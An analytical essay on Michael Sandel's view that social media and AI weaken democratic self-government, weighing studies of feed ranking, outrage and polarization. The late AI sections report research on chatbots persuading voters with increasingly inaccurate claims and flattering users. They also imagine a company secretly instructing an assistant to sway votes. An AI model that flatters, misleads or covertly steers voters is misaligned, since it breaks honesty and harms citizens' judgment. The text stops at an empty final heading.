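# Michael Sandel on whether AI and digital platforms erode democratic deliberation and self-government

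## What does Michael Sandel mean by self-government?

Michael Sandel is an American political philosopher who has taught at Harvard since 1980 and reached a large public with his Socratic lectures on justice, in which he questions the audience. Sandbu (2026), in *The Harvard professor who foresaw our age of anger*, calls him a lifetime critic of the kind of liberal philosophy that has influenced Western politics for half a century. In recent years, Sandel has worried that social media and artificial intelligence weaken citizens' ability to reason together and govern themselves. This worry can be understood only through his account of self-government, which he developed before social media existed, chiefly in *Democracy's Discontent* (1996).

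### Two ideas of freedom

Sandel began the book by asking why Americans in the mid-1990s did not trust their government or believe they had much say in it, even though the country was rich, had won the Cold War and had become fairer to women and minorities. He traced this discontent to two fears, that people were losing control of the forces that govern their lives and that the moral fabric of community was unraveling, from the family up to the nation. He thought neither party could address these fears because both held the same mistaken assumption about freedom.

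On that assumption, people are free when they can choose their own ends. Republicans rely on this idea when they call taxation for welfare a kind of forced charity, since the tax overrides people's choices about their own money. So do Democrats who want the state to guarantee income, housing and health care because people in desperate need cannot choose freely. In *The Politics of Public Identity* (2000), the text of a lecture based on the book, Sandel calls this the "consumerist" vision of freedom. He contrasts it with an older idea, which he calls civic or republican. (The word refers to a tradition of thought going back to Aristotle, not to the Republican Party.) On the civic view, people are free when they share in self-rule, which means deliberating with fellow citizens about the common good and having a real say in what becomes of their community.

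A liberal can treat politics as something people may choose if they like it, as others choose sailing, and Sandel accepts that the two ideas are compatible to this extent. They differ on what self-rule requires of citizens. To deliberate well, citizens need a knowledge of public affairs, a sense of belonging and a concern for the whole, all of which they have to acquire somewhere. Sandel calls these by their old name, civic virtues. If freedom depends on self-government, and self-government depends on civic virtue, then a community that cares about freedom has to care what sort of character its institutions produce, and so cannot stay neutral about how its citizens live. Sandel calls a politics that cultivates these virtues "formative".

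The modern liberal state tries to stay neutral. Because people disagree about the best way to live, it endorses no answer and supplies rights and fair procedures within which they can pursue their own. Sandel calls this state the procedural republic. He thinks it rests on a picture of the person that he had already attacked in his first book, *Liberalism and the Limits of Justice* (1982): the "unencumbered self", which stands apart from all its attachments and owes nothing that it has not agreed to owe. The picture leaves out obligations that most people recognise but never agreed to, such as loyalty to a family or solidarity with a people. It also misleads people about power. In an April 2026 interview, Gardels's *The Vulnerability Of The Liberal Neutral State*, Sandel grants that choosing for oneself is an alluring idea of freedom, but says that it cuts people off from the power they could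 have by deciding things together.

Sandel therefore argued in 1996 that the procedural republic cannot secure the liberty it promises, because it cannot inspire the civic engagement that liberty requires. His historical case rests on timing, since the consumerist idea triumphed in the same decades that Americans came to feel powerless. But much else happened in those decades, and Sandel concedes part of the point. He attributes some of that sense of powerlessness to insecure jobs in a global economy, and in *In Search of a Public Philosophy* (1997) he allows that liberal philosophy is not wholly responsible for the state of public discourse. The hard question seems to be how much liberal philosophy contributed, and a history of ideas cannot settle it.

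### What an economy does to citizens

The change shows most clearly in how Americans argue about economics. They now mostly ask how much an economy produces and how fairly it distributes the output. Through much of the nineteenth century, Sandel says, they also asked what sort of citizens an economy produces. He calls this the political economy of citizenship. Thomas Jefferson opposed large-scale manufacturing because of its effect on citizens, not on prosperity. He feared that factories would gather in big cities a class of people who owned no property and were ill equipped to share in self-rule.

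The meaning of "free labour" shifted in the same way, as Montani (2025) points out in *La democrazia stanca*, a review of the Italian translation. For most of the nineteenth century, free labour meant work that equipped people to think and act as independent citizens. By the end of the century, labour counted as free if the worker and employer had agreed to the terms.

Sandel's best example is Louis Brandeis, an activist lawyer of the Progressive Era (the reform period of the early twentieth century) who later sat on the Supreme Court. Brandeis wanted to break up the trusts, the giant combinations that dominated American industry, mainly to protect self-government rather than to lower prices. Sandel writes in *Public Philosophy*, a later collection of essays, that Brandeis saw both a direct and an indirect threat from big business. A large enough company can overwhelm democratic institutions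 and defy their control, and it can also wear away the moral and civic capacities that its workers need as citizens. Brandeis wanted workers to have good food, housing and education, but warned that a country could have all of these "and have a nation of slaves".

Brandeis also didn't want a big government to match the big companies, because it would only add to what he called the curse of bigness. Theodore Roosevelt and the writer Herbert Croly disagreed. They thought that large corporations were permanent, that the national government therefore had to grow until it could control them, and that Americans had to learn to see themselves as one national community. Sandel is interested in how much the two camps had in common. When Woodrow Wilson, who leaned towards Brandeis, ran against Roosevelt for president in 1912, both sides judged economic institutions partly by whether they strengthened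 or weakened the qualities that self-government needs.

That standard then dropped out of the law on monopolies. In 1938 Franklin Roosevelt put Thurman Arnold in charge of the Justice Department's antitrust division. Arnold pursued monopolies vigorously, but on the different ground that they raised the "price of pork chops, bread, spectacles, drugs, and plumbing". Later the Chicago School, a movement in law and economics, narrowed the field further, until consumer welfare became the dominant test. The New Republic's *The Threat Monopolies Pose to Democracy*, a review of Tim Wu's book on Brandeis's theme, sketches this history.

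The two tests give different results when a big company charges low prices. Suppose a chain store undercuts every independent shop in a town. Shoppers gain, so Arnold has no complaint as long as prices stay low. Brandeis would still object, because employees of a distant firm have replaced the town's independent proprietors. (A social media company that charges its users nothing passes a price test even more easily.) But applying the civic test can mean higher prices. The historian Thomas McCraw argued in *Prophets of Regulation* (1984) that Brandeis misunderstood why big business had arisen, and consistently favoured policies that were certain to leave consumers worse off. Sandel could grant this and reply that consumer welfare is not the only thing that counts. That is fair, but it leaves open how much consumers should give up, and people on low wages would feel the higher prices first.

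### Railways, the telegraph and the missing public

The Progressives also gave Sandel a precedent for technology advancing faster than political community. By the early twentieth century, railways, the telephone, the telegraph and the daily newspaper had tied Americans together more closely than ever. The journalist William Allen White thought these inventions had made the nation a neighbourhood in which all people could understand one another. The social reformer Jane Addams was less sure, writing that unless people took pride in their common project and saw it as their own, "the mere mechanical fact of interdependence amounts to nothing".

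*Democracy's Discontent* (1996) has a chapter on community and self-government in this period, and Sandel wrote about the philosopher John Dewey the same year in *Dewey Rides Again*, an essay for The New York Review of Books. In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), Dewey argued that steam, electricity and railways broke up the small communities in which Americans had lived. These communities gave way to what he called the Great Society, a vast web of people who depended on one another's work, but no "Great Community" came with it. People relied on strangers across a continent with whom they shared no purposes, and they had no political institutions fit for an economy of that size. Dewey found it ironic that Americans clung to an individualist philosophy just when the individual counted for less. He hoped that new institutions, above all schools, would equip citizens to act effectively in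 the new economy.

Sandel accepts Dewey's diagnosis but doubts part of his solution. Dewey assumed that the Great Community would be national, but Sandel thinks the nation proved too vast for that, except in extraordinary moments such as war. By the 1990s the gap had opened again, this time between national politics and a global economy. Sandel did not expect a sense of world citizenship to close it, because he thought most people organise their lives around smaller loyalties. He argued that civic virtue therefore has to start in families, schools, congregations and workplaces, and that citizens must then learn to live with several, sometimes conflicting, loyalties.

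This precedent gives some support to the claim that connecting people does not by itself turn them into a public. But Dewey blamed a whole industrial economy, of which the telegraph was one part, so the precedent does not show that the telegraph itself did harm.

### The 2022 edition

Sandel reissued the book in 2022 as *Democracy's Discontent: A New Edition for Our Perilous Times*. The most exact account of the changes is in *Michael Sandel*, a hostile review by the political scientist David Lewis Schaefer in the Washington Free Beacon. Sandel dropped the whole first part, on how American constitutional law moved towards neutrality, and left the economic history unchanged, as far as Schaefer could tell. He added an introduction, a short chapter on the political economy of citizenship, and a long epilogue on capitalism and democracy since the 1990s.

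The new material is mainly about globalisation and finance. Sandel argues that leaders of both parties put their faith in markets and let the winners use their wealth to capture government, and that Donald Trump's election in 2016 was a symptom of the damage. Win McCormack, in The New Republic's *The Failure of a Public Philosophy*, quotes some of the figures: finance took 10 to 15 percent of American corporate profits in the 1950s and 1960s, and 40 percent by 2001. In the introduction, Sandel returns to Brandeis and says that having only a few big airlines makes flights more expensive, but that the greater problem with bigness is that it obstructs the capacity for self-government. From the new edition, Schaefer and McCormack mention airlines, drug makers, banks and car makers, but neither reviewer reports anything on technology firms. In the April 2026 interview, however, Sandel extended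 the old republican worry about concentrated power to social media companies.

### Can communities be trusted with character?

Sandel himself raised some of the strongest doubts about his theory. He writes in *Democracy's Discontent* that there was no golden age. The republican tradition coexisted with slavery, the exclusion of women, property qualifications for voting and hostility to immigrants, and at times it supplied the arguments for them. If citizenship requires virtue, someone can always claim that a given group lacks it. He answers in the 1997 essay that a democratic republican need not think virtue is fixed by birth or station, because institutions can form good citizens.

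Sandel admits that this answer replaces the danger of exclusion with the danger of coercion. Benjamin Rush, who signed the Declaration of Independence, wanted "to convert men into republican machines". Rousseau wanted a founder who would change human nature, and he saw long debates as a sign that a state was in decline. Sandel thinks Rousseau's mistake was to believe in a single common good that nobody could reasonably dispute. He prefers the America that Alexis de Tocqueville described in the 1830s, where townships, schools and churches formed citizens in different ways and people argued constantly. He grants that even there "bad communities may form bad characters", and that spreading power reduces this risk but does not eliminate it.

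The economist Daron Acemoglu, who shared the Nobel Prize in 2024, pressed Sandel on this in March 2026, in *Reclaiming Democracy From the Market*. Acemoglu agreed with "90%" of what Sandel said about community. But he objected that some religious communities in the United States and Europe use social pressure or indoctrination to stop young members from leaving, and that others are hostile to people who are openly gay or atheist. He had found no satisfying answer to this in Sandel's work, and Sandel replied that there is no easy one. Sandel said the best protection is to build communities that stay open to argument about what their traditions require. He said that excluding moral conviction from public life is no safer, because it leaves a void that religious fundamentalism or hyper-nationalism will fill.

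Acemoglu then argued that diverse communities can flourish without becoming oppressive only if the law upholds a core of individual freedoms. Sandel called such rights indispensable and disputed only their basis. He would defend free speech, for instance, because citizens need it to criticise the government and challenge the majority.

Acemoglu seems more persuasive in this exchange. Open argument is a good safeguard in a community that already permits it, but it does little for a nineteen-year-old in a closed community, who needs a right to leave whether or not she ever takes part in politics.

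Two further objections came up in Sandel's April interview with Nathan Gardels, the editor of the magazine Noema. Forty years earlier, the sociologist Daniel Bell had told Sandel and Gardels that no society can survive if it turns non-negotiable moral and cultural questions into political ones. The British philosopher John Gray holds that people will never share one conception of the good life. In Gardels's *What Comes After Liberalism*, Gray looks to something like the Middle Ages, when many jurisdictions existed side by side under different rules.

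Sandel has some sympathy with Gray, because American federalism rests on a similar idea and people learn to govern in small places first. But he thinks some questions need a decision for the whole nation or beyond it. He disagrees outright with Bell, arguing that nobody can know which questions are non-negotiable until people have tried to persuade one another. He contrasts a "tolerance of avoidance", which keeps moral disputes out of politics, with a "pluralism of engagement", which brings them in. He says avoidance breeds a sense of bad faith, and cites *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 abortion ruling in which the Supreme Court professed neutrality on the moral status of the fetus but laid down rules for each trimester that appeared to presuppose an answer. His example of engagement is same-sex marriage. People found that they had gay friends, neighbours, sons and daughters, they discussed the issue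 in families and congregations, and the public changed its mind about the moral question itself.

Same-sex marriage is a good example, though less clear-cut than Sandel suggests. The Supreme Court legalized it nationwide in 2015 as a matter of constitutional rights. Much of the persuasion he describes also came from knowing someone gay, which is not quite public deliberation. And Americans have argued about the morality of abortion for half a century without agreeing. This does not refute Sandel, since he does not promise agreement, but it suggests that Bell was right about some questions.

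Thomas Nagel called the unencumbered self a caricature in a 2006 review of *Public Philosophy* for The New York Review of Books. John Rawls, the leading liberal theorist of the twentieth century and Sandel's main target, built his case on the importance of religious commitments and family ties. Because people care deeply about different things, in ways they cannot change, Rawls did not want the state to impose one group's values on everyone.

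Nagel's larger objection is that a state can coerce all its members and claims to act in the name of all of them, so it needs limits that a church or a family does not. On Nagel's reading, Sandel makes rights depend on the worth of the ends they serve, and would therefore protect a march against segregation but not a march by Nazis. By the same rule, a majority that thinks homosexuality is sinful should forbid a gay rights parade. Nagel wrote that if the state sets out to create virtue, the result may be pleasant when people with Sandel's ideals are in charge, but under people with other ideals it will be "theocracy, fascism, or communism". He conceded in a footnote that marriage is a special case because it is a public institution, so anyone who argues for gay marriage is asking the state to judge what gay relationships are worth.

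Nagel is persuasive on Rawls, but this only partly weakens Sandel's theory, because the claim that self-rule takes practised citizens does not depend on his critique of the unencumbered self. Nagel's objection about force is more serious, but it applies most strongly to a state whose officials choose the virtues and enforce them. In the civil rights movement, by contrast, which Sandel regards as the best modern example of republican politics, civic education took place in Black churches and mass meetings, as McCormack recounts. A more modest version of the theory therefore survives Nagel's criticism. Workplaces, markets and media shape people's habits even if nobody intends it, and citizens can reasonably ask what those habits are and whether to change the rules that produce them. Changing the rules still requires state power, so every such proposal again raises Nagel's question about the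 limits of that power.

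## How does Sandel think social media damage public debate, and is he right?

Sandel has made his case against social media mostly in interviews, most fully in his April 2026 conversation with Gardels. There he traces the damage to the companies' business model. They earn their money from advertising targeted with personal data, so they have to keep people looking at their screens for as long as possible, both to gather the data and to show the ads. Anger keeps people looking, he argues, so the feeds supply "a steady stream of outrage", which coarsens public discourse. Sandel had already called the business model corrupting in 2023, when he spoke to the Spanish magazine Telos for Benítez's *El peligro no es que sea difícil distinguir lo real*.

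In the Telos interview he also complains that social media give people news and opinions that match their own. This keeps them from engaging with other views, when democracy needs persuasion and argument across differences. He says the capacity to listen is what is most lacking, by which he means trying to understand the convictions behind someone else's opinion. People have to practise this, and he thinks shouting matches and targeted ads undermine the habit. It is easy to infer that like-minded feeds undermine it too, though he doesn't quite say so, because someone who rarely meets an opposing view gets little practice.

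These two complaints can both be true, though they seem to conflict. Feeds could shut people off from their opponents and still keep enraging them by mostly showing them their own side's angry posts about the other side.

Gardels suggested to Sandel that earlier republics feared too much power in one place, whereas social media create the opposite problem by scattering public communication. Sandel replied that we have "the worst of both worlds", because communication has split into private streams while a few companies hold the concentrated power that republicans have always feared. The publisher of a town's only newspaper was also powerful, but residents could argue about the same front page, whereas people with personalised feeds cannot see what the company shows their neighbours.

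Suppose a woman chooses a video app, sets it to show what she likes, and enjoys an hour each evening of gardening, football and jokes about politicians she dislikes. According to the consumerist view of freedom, she has lost nothing, since she gets what she wants and can leave at any time. Now suppose that her town is about to vote on closing its hospital. Her neighbours have spent their evenings watching other videos, and few of them have heard the case against their own view. According to the civic view, the whole town has lost something, even if everyone is content. How much it has lost depends on what people would otherwise have done with the hour, and the loss is very small if they would have watched game shows.

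### Does outrage make money?

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) tested the link between hostility and revenue in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*. They recruited 742 people to install a browser extension, a small program that can alter web pages. For six weeks, the extension hid rude or disrespectful text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a randomly chosen group. It removed only about 7% of what people in that group would have seen, but they spent 9% less time on Facebook and saw 27% fewer ads there. They saw 6% fewer ads on Twitter.

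So toxic posts do bring in money, and a company that hides them when its competitors don't will probably lose some. It may also lose users to those competitors, because people in this group spent 22% more time on related websites that the extension did not alter. This gives Sandel a good reason to want a rule for the whole industry.

But hostile posts don't always keep people on a platform longer. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change the feeds of Facebook, Reddit and X users for up to six months around the 2024 American election. They had 9,386 participants and tested five gentler ways of ranking posts, such as moving up those that showed curiosity or compassion. Compared with a control group, people spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook but 0.32 minutes more on X. The extension could not change feeds on phones, but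 if the result holds there too, X was showing people more hostility than its business required.

### Do feeds spread outrage?

Most large platforms rank posts by engagement, putting first the posts that software predicts people will click, like or answer. The evidence for Sandel is strong here. Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared Twitter's ranking with a plain chronological feed. The ranking amplified emotional posts hostile to the other political side, and users said these made them feel worse about their opponents. Users also did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm picked. The contented woman with the video app may therefore be less typical than the consumerist view implies.

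Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment in which William Brady and his colleagues built three feeds and randomly assigned them to 2,000 users of Bluesky, a smaller, left-leaning platform, for eight weeks around the 2024 election. The feed ranked by engagement showed users about 37% more moral outrage and political content than a chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. The third feed, which reduced the reach of extreme and very frequent posters, showed users less outrage, and after the election they enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement-ranked feed.

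Sandel in particular ought to worry that when X users answer their opponents, which is roughly what he wants citizens to do, the algorithm may learn to show them more provocative posts. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 715 American users professed with those in their X feeds. Epstein explained in 404 Media's *X’s Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* that replies made up only 6.8% of users' interactions, but that the algorithm seems to learn a lot from them. People often reply to posts that clash with their values, and the algorithm then shows them more of those posts.

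### Does the outrage change people?

This link is weaker. During the 2020 presidential election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics on large experiments. One of them, reported in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), moved some users to a chronological feed for three months. Those users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but more content from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes and their hostility towards supporters of the other party (affective polarization) did not measurably change.

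There are two reasons to be careful with this result. Facebook took emergency measures against false claims of voter fraud during part of the study, so the ordinary feed may have been milder than usual. Iyer (2023) also reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed to monitor its independence, judged the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers.

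A more targeted experiment did find an effect. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), which Science published in 2025 under a new title, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a language model to identify political posts that expressed hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and similar attitudes. For a week in the summer of 2024, they moved these posts down in some X users' feeds and up in others', leaving most of the feed unchanged. The 1,256 participants then rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer of these posts made people 2.1 points warmer, and seeing more made them 2.5 points colder. People who saw fewer also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey.

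Stray and colleagues found something similar over a much longer period. Their gentler feeds narrowed the gap between how people felt about their own party and the other one by about 1.5 points. Their full index of polarization changed by 0.027 standard deviations, which is tiny compared with the ordinary differences between people. They note that American polarization has grown by about 0.6 points a year, so 1.5 points undoes two and a half years of growth. This comparison is accurate, but it makes the effect sound bigger than it is because the yearly growth is small.

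Sandel's claim is about discourse, and the experiments conflict on whether changing people's feeds changes how they behave. Brady's team found no significant change in what people posted, liked or shared. But when Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts, the toxicity of people's own posts and comments fell by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, so people do seem to become ruder when they see rude posts. None of these experiments measured whether people gave reasons or weighed other people's. The nearest measures are probably empathy for the other side and knowledge of the news, and the gentler feeds did not improve either.

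### Like-minded feeds

Sandel is partly right that feeds match people's opinions. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) looked at all active adult Facebook users in the United States. The median user got 50% of what they saw from like-minded friends, pages and groups, and 15% from those with opposing political views. But only a fifth of users got more than three quarters of their content from like-minded sources, and politics made up about 7% of what the median user saw.

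In an experiment with 23,377 volunteers, the same team reduced like-minded content from 54% to 36% of some participants' feeds for three months. This had no measurable effect on eight kinds of attitude, including affective polarization and belief in false claims, and the team could rule out all but small effects. Those participants also liked and shared the remaining like-minded posts at a higher rate than before. People seem to want agreement, and changing how posts are ranked won't remove that desire.

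Algorithms don't always narrow what people see, either. Iyer notes that the chronological feed in the 2020 study contained less from both the other side and like-minded sources than Facebook's normal feed did. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues found that the algorithm raised the conservative share of the political posts Democrats saw from 5.4% to 9.3%. Sandel's complaint about narrowing is therefore weaker than his complaint about outrage. Reducing outrage may also make narrowing worse. When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by what users said they wanted, anger and partisan hostility fell, but users may have seen more from their own side.

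### Who controls the feed

The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues supports Sandel's worry about concentrated power better than anything he cites. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 American users of X to use either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one for seven weeks. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' opinions to the right. Users who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to think well of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The algorithm showed users 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists. Switching to it had no effect on affective polarization or on which party people supported.

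Switching the algorithm off changed nothing. People had started to follow conservative activists while using it, and they kept following them afterwards. This may explain why the 2020 studies found so little effect, since those studies tested switching it off for people who had used it for years. However, people who had picked the chronological feed may also have differed from the rest in ways nobody measured.

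The shift need not have been deliberate. An earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured the right before Elon Musk bought the company. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, set up dummy accounts with Democratic or Republican tastes and found that TikTok's feed also treated the two sides unequally. For a republican like Sandel, the owner's intentions matter less than one company's power to move opinion this way without citizens having a say.

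### Why experiments can't settle the question

Nearly all of these studies change one person's feed and leave everyone else's alone. That is a good way to find out how a feed affects its reader, but Sandel's claim is about a whole society. If every feed on a platform rewarded calm posts, politicians and journalists would have a reason to write differently, and even people who never use the platform might notice. Experiments on scattered individuals don't measure these wider effects, or what years of use had already done to both the treatment and control groups before the study began.

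Stray and colleagues expect that the effects would be larger if a platform changed its feed for everyone. They may well be right. In the laboratory study *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025), rankings kept adjusting to what participants chose, and personalisation combined with a reward for engagement polarized the audience. But Sandel can't count effects that haven't been observed on real platforms as evidence for his view. Users might adapt to calmer feeds or get their outrage elsewhere. Sandel himself lists talk radio and podcasts among the angry media, and talk radio was angry long before personalised feeds existed.

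Engagement ranking seems to make political talk online angrier and people slightly more hostile. It is still unclear whether it has made Americans worse at governing themselves.

### Would his remedies work?

Sandel told Gardels that he would ban targeted advertising online and require the companies to fund themselves in other ways, such as subscriptions. None of the experiments changed how a company earns money, so nobody has tested his proposal. A ban would remove one reason to collect personal data. But if it still allowed untargeted ads, which pay by the number of people who see them, companies would want attention as much as ever. Subscriptions weaken that motive but don't remove it, because people cancel services they rarely use.

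Subscriptions also raise a problem of access. When Meta began to offer Europeans Facebook and Instagram without ads in November 2023, it charged €9.99 a month on the web. Many people would not pay that, some because they could not afford it. Sandel complains that people without degrees have almost no place in Congress, so he is unlikely to want a public forum that shuts out the poor. A forum funded by subscriptions would need a free tier or a public subsidy to include them, and he has not said who would pay for it.

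In the United States, a ban would also face a First Amendment challenge. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using pharmacy records to target their sales pitches at particular doctors. Sandel defends free speech because citizens need it to govern themselves, so by his reasoning an ad for running shoes has a much weaker claim to protection than a campaign against closing a hospital. Such a campaign may need cheap ads that reach only the people concerned. He could exempt political advertising, but that would still allow targeting where it matters most to self-government.

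The experiments suggest that changing the ranking itself would be a more direct remedy, and this can be done without deleting anything. Chenyan Jia, who worked on the 2024 experiment on X, told Northeastern University that her team reordered posts rather than removing them because removal might raise concerns about censorship. In the study by Stray and colleagues, adding news from credible sources reduced polarization as much as any other change, but it also gave people a slightly worse experience. People who hold the consumerist view would judge that feed differently from people who hold the civic view. If a government required such changes, officials would have to decide which posts count as constructive, a power that Nagel would not want to give them.

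Sandel also likes Australia's ban on social media accounts for children under 16, which took effect on 10 December 2025. Companies that don't comply face fines of up to A$49.5 million, but the ban does not punish children or parents. In January 2026 the government announced that platforms had closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. That shows the companies could act on a large scale, but the count doesn't show how many teenagers opened new accounts or what the others did with their time. One year is also too short to test Sandel's reason for caring about the ban, since even the oldest children it affects cannot vote before December 2027.

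The free-speech objection to the ban is awkward for Sandel because its legal basis is very close to his own defence of free speech. Two fifteen-year-olds, and separately Reddit, asked Australia's High Court to strike the law down because it burdens political communication. Australia has no bill of rights, and its judges infer the freedom of political communication from the constitution's creation of a representative government. Sandel could answer that fifteen-year-olds can still argue about politics at school and at home, and that a feed built to hold their attention is a bad place to learn how. But age checks affect adults too, because platforms may ask them to prove their age, and some people will only criticise the powerful if they can stay anonymous.

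## What does AI add to the danger?

A social media feed ranks what people have posted, while generative AI can write the posts, fake videos and argue with voters one to one. Sandel has said much less about this than about social media. His remarks come from interviews and public events between 2023 and 2026, where AI is usually one subject among several.

### If people stop caring what is true

Asked about "post-truth" in the 2023 Telos interview, Sandel said that democracy needs at least the possibility of truth in public information. He said that AI can produce deepfakes (fabricated video or audio of real people) and false news, which may do democracy great harm. But he thought the deeper danger was that a generation might grow up not caring whether a claim is true. Such people would see politics as a shouting match and, if they voted at all, would vote for their own team without judging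 its arguments.

Sandel didn't set this out as a formal argument, and it needs some help to become one. It seems to run like this:

1. AI makes convincing fakes common.
2. When people often fail to tell real from fake, many of them stop trying.
3. People who have stopped trying come to feel that the difference doesn't matter.
4. People who feel that way back their side without weighing what it says.
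5. Deliberation consists in weighing what people say, so it fails among such citizens, and self-government fails with it.

The beginning and end of this argument are close to what Sandel says, but the steps from being fooled to giving up, and from giving up to not caring, are not his. He warns that young people may lose interest in the truth unless schools teach them to recognise fakes and understand how the media work, but he doesn't explain how this would happen.

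There is some evidence that fakes make people give up on the truth. In *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed 2,005 people in Britain different versions of a faked video of Barack Obama. The deceptive versions mostly left people unsure rather than fooled, and those who were unsure trusted news on social media less. But people who distrust the news may still care a great deal about the truth.

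Suppose a voter sees a video of her mayor taking a bribe and can't tell whether it is real. She might ignore it because she thinks everything is faked nowadays, or she might say it makes no difference because the mayor belongs to her party. She stops weighing evidence in both cases, but only the second response shows that she doesn't care whether the video is real. Sandel fears this indifference. A reliable mark on genuine videos would do nothing to change it, though it would help a voter who had given up on telling real videos from fake ones. Lessons in spotting fakes would also mainly help that voter.

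Voting out of party loyalty is also much older than AI. In *The American Voter* (1960), Angus Campbell and colleagues described Americans who stayed loyal to a party, often their parents', while knowing little about its policies. AI could still make this habit more common, but Sandel's argument needs evidence that it does.

### Chatbots that persuade

The best recent evidence on AI and political opinion suggests a somewhat different danger, which is that chatbots can change people's opinions through conversation. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, instructing 19 language models to argue for positions on 707 political issues. A conversation moved people's opinions roughly 40 to 50% more than a short written message from the same model did, and more than a third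 of the shift remained a month later. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added little. The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims.

Those claims became less accurate as the models became more persuasive. The team checked more than 466,000 claims and rated about 19% as mostly inaccurate. In the setup the researchers had tuned to be most persuasive, about 30% were mostly inaccurate.

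*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Hause Lin, Gabriela Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which chatbots argued for candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections. Before the 2024 American election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the shifts were around 10 points. In all three countries, the chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. When the researchers stopped a chatbot from using facts and evidence, it was much less persuasive.

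That last result is awkward for Sandel, because if people no longer cared whether claims were true, a chatbot should be almost as persuasive without facts. The participants seem to have cared, but some of them believed false claims. A long list of facts may impress people, whatever the facts are. But Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found in *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (2024) that evidence from a chatbot, nearly all of it accurate, could also lead people towards the truth. Their participants' belief in a conspiracy theory they had chosen fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

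Participants in all these experiments were paid to talk to a chatbot about a set subject. Few voters would choose to spend ten minutes with a chatbot they knew the other side had built to convert them. It would be more worrying if a company secretly instructed a general assistant, which people already use for recipes and homework, to sway voters. In the British experiments, training and instructions affected persuasion more than the size of the model did, so the people who write the instructions could have considerable influence. This would be the concentrated power that Sandel fears in social media companies, and it might be harder to detect because conversations are private and vary.

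### The virtual and the actual

In January 2024 Sandel led public discussions on the ethics of AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos and at Harvard. At Harvard he named four familiar worries: computers will take people's jobs, they will amplify human biases, privacy will suffer and democracy will decay. According to Harvard Gazette's *Will tech change what it means to be human?* (2024), he then spent 75 minutes on a fifth worry, the question in the article's title.

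Sandel showed a clip in which the actor Michael B. Jordan objected to using AI to put the late Sidney Poitier in new films, because Poitier had not agreed. When Sandel asked what Jordan would think if Poitier had agreed, Jordan was still troubled and, after some thought, said the result would lack authenticity. Sandel also asked the audience whom they would trust more to find them a life partner, a dating app or their mother.

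Poitier's case resembles Sandel's argument against consumerist freedom. If Jordan is right, something can be lost even when everyone involved has consented. At Davos, Sandel worried that people might mistake virtual community and connection for the real thing, according to Digital Watch's *Ethics in the Age of AI* (2024), a machine-generated report of the session. He again discussed losing the distinction between the virtual and the real in June 2025, on a podcast with Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns to change how companies design technology.

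This has a less clear connection to self-government. Sandel treats it as a question about being human and lists democratic decay separately. But the MIT professor Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology, warned in a keynote that chatbots built for companionship are bad for democracy as well as for individuals, according to Harvard Gazette's *Why virtual isn’t actual, especially when it comes to friends* (2023). One plausible reason is that friends and neighbours sometimes disagree with people and want things from them, so dealing with them is practice for citizenship. A chatbot that a company designs to please its customers offers much less of this practice.

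On a panel at LibCon2025, a conference on liberal democracy, Clay Shirky, who works on AI in education at New York University, explained why chatbots flatter people. The UnPopulist published the transcript as *Can AI Heal the Divides That Social Media Created?* Developers show people pairs of answers, ask which they prefer and adjust the model towards the preferred kind. This would make chatbots more accurate if people mainly wanted the truth, but people also like to hear that they are right, so it produces flattery. When OpenAI released a less flattering version of ChatGPT, Shirky said, so many users protested that the company promised within 72 hours to bring the old one back.

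Shirky's account adds to Sandel's argument about truth by suggesting that people could become comfortably indifferent to it by asking a machine that usually agrees with them, as well as through a flood of fakes. The moderator, Mike Masnick, replied that newer models flatter less, and described one that had bluntly criticised his draft. Shirky answered that Masnick was not an average user. Both may be right, since a company can train a model to be blunt and many customers may still prefer one that flatters them.

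### Lost work as a civic loss

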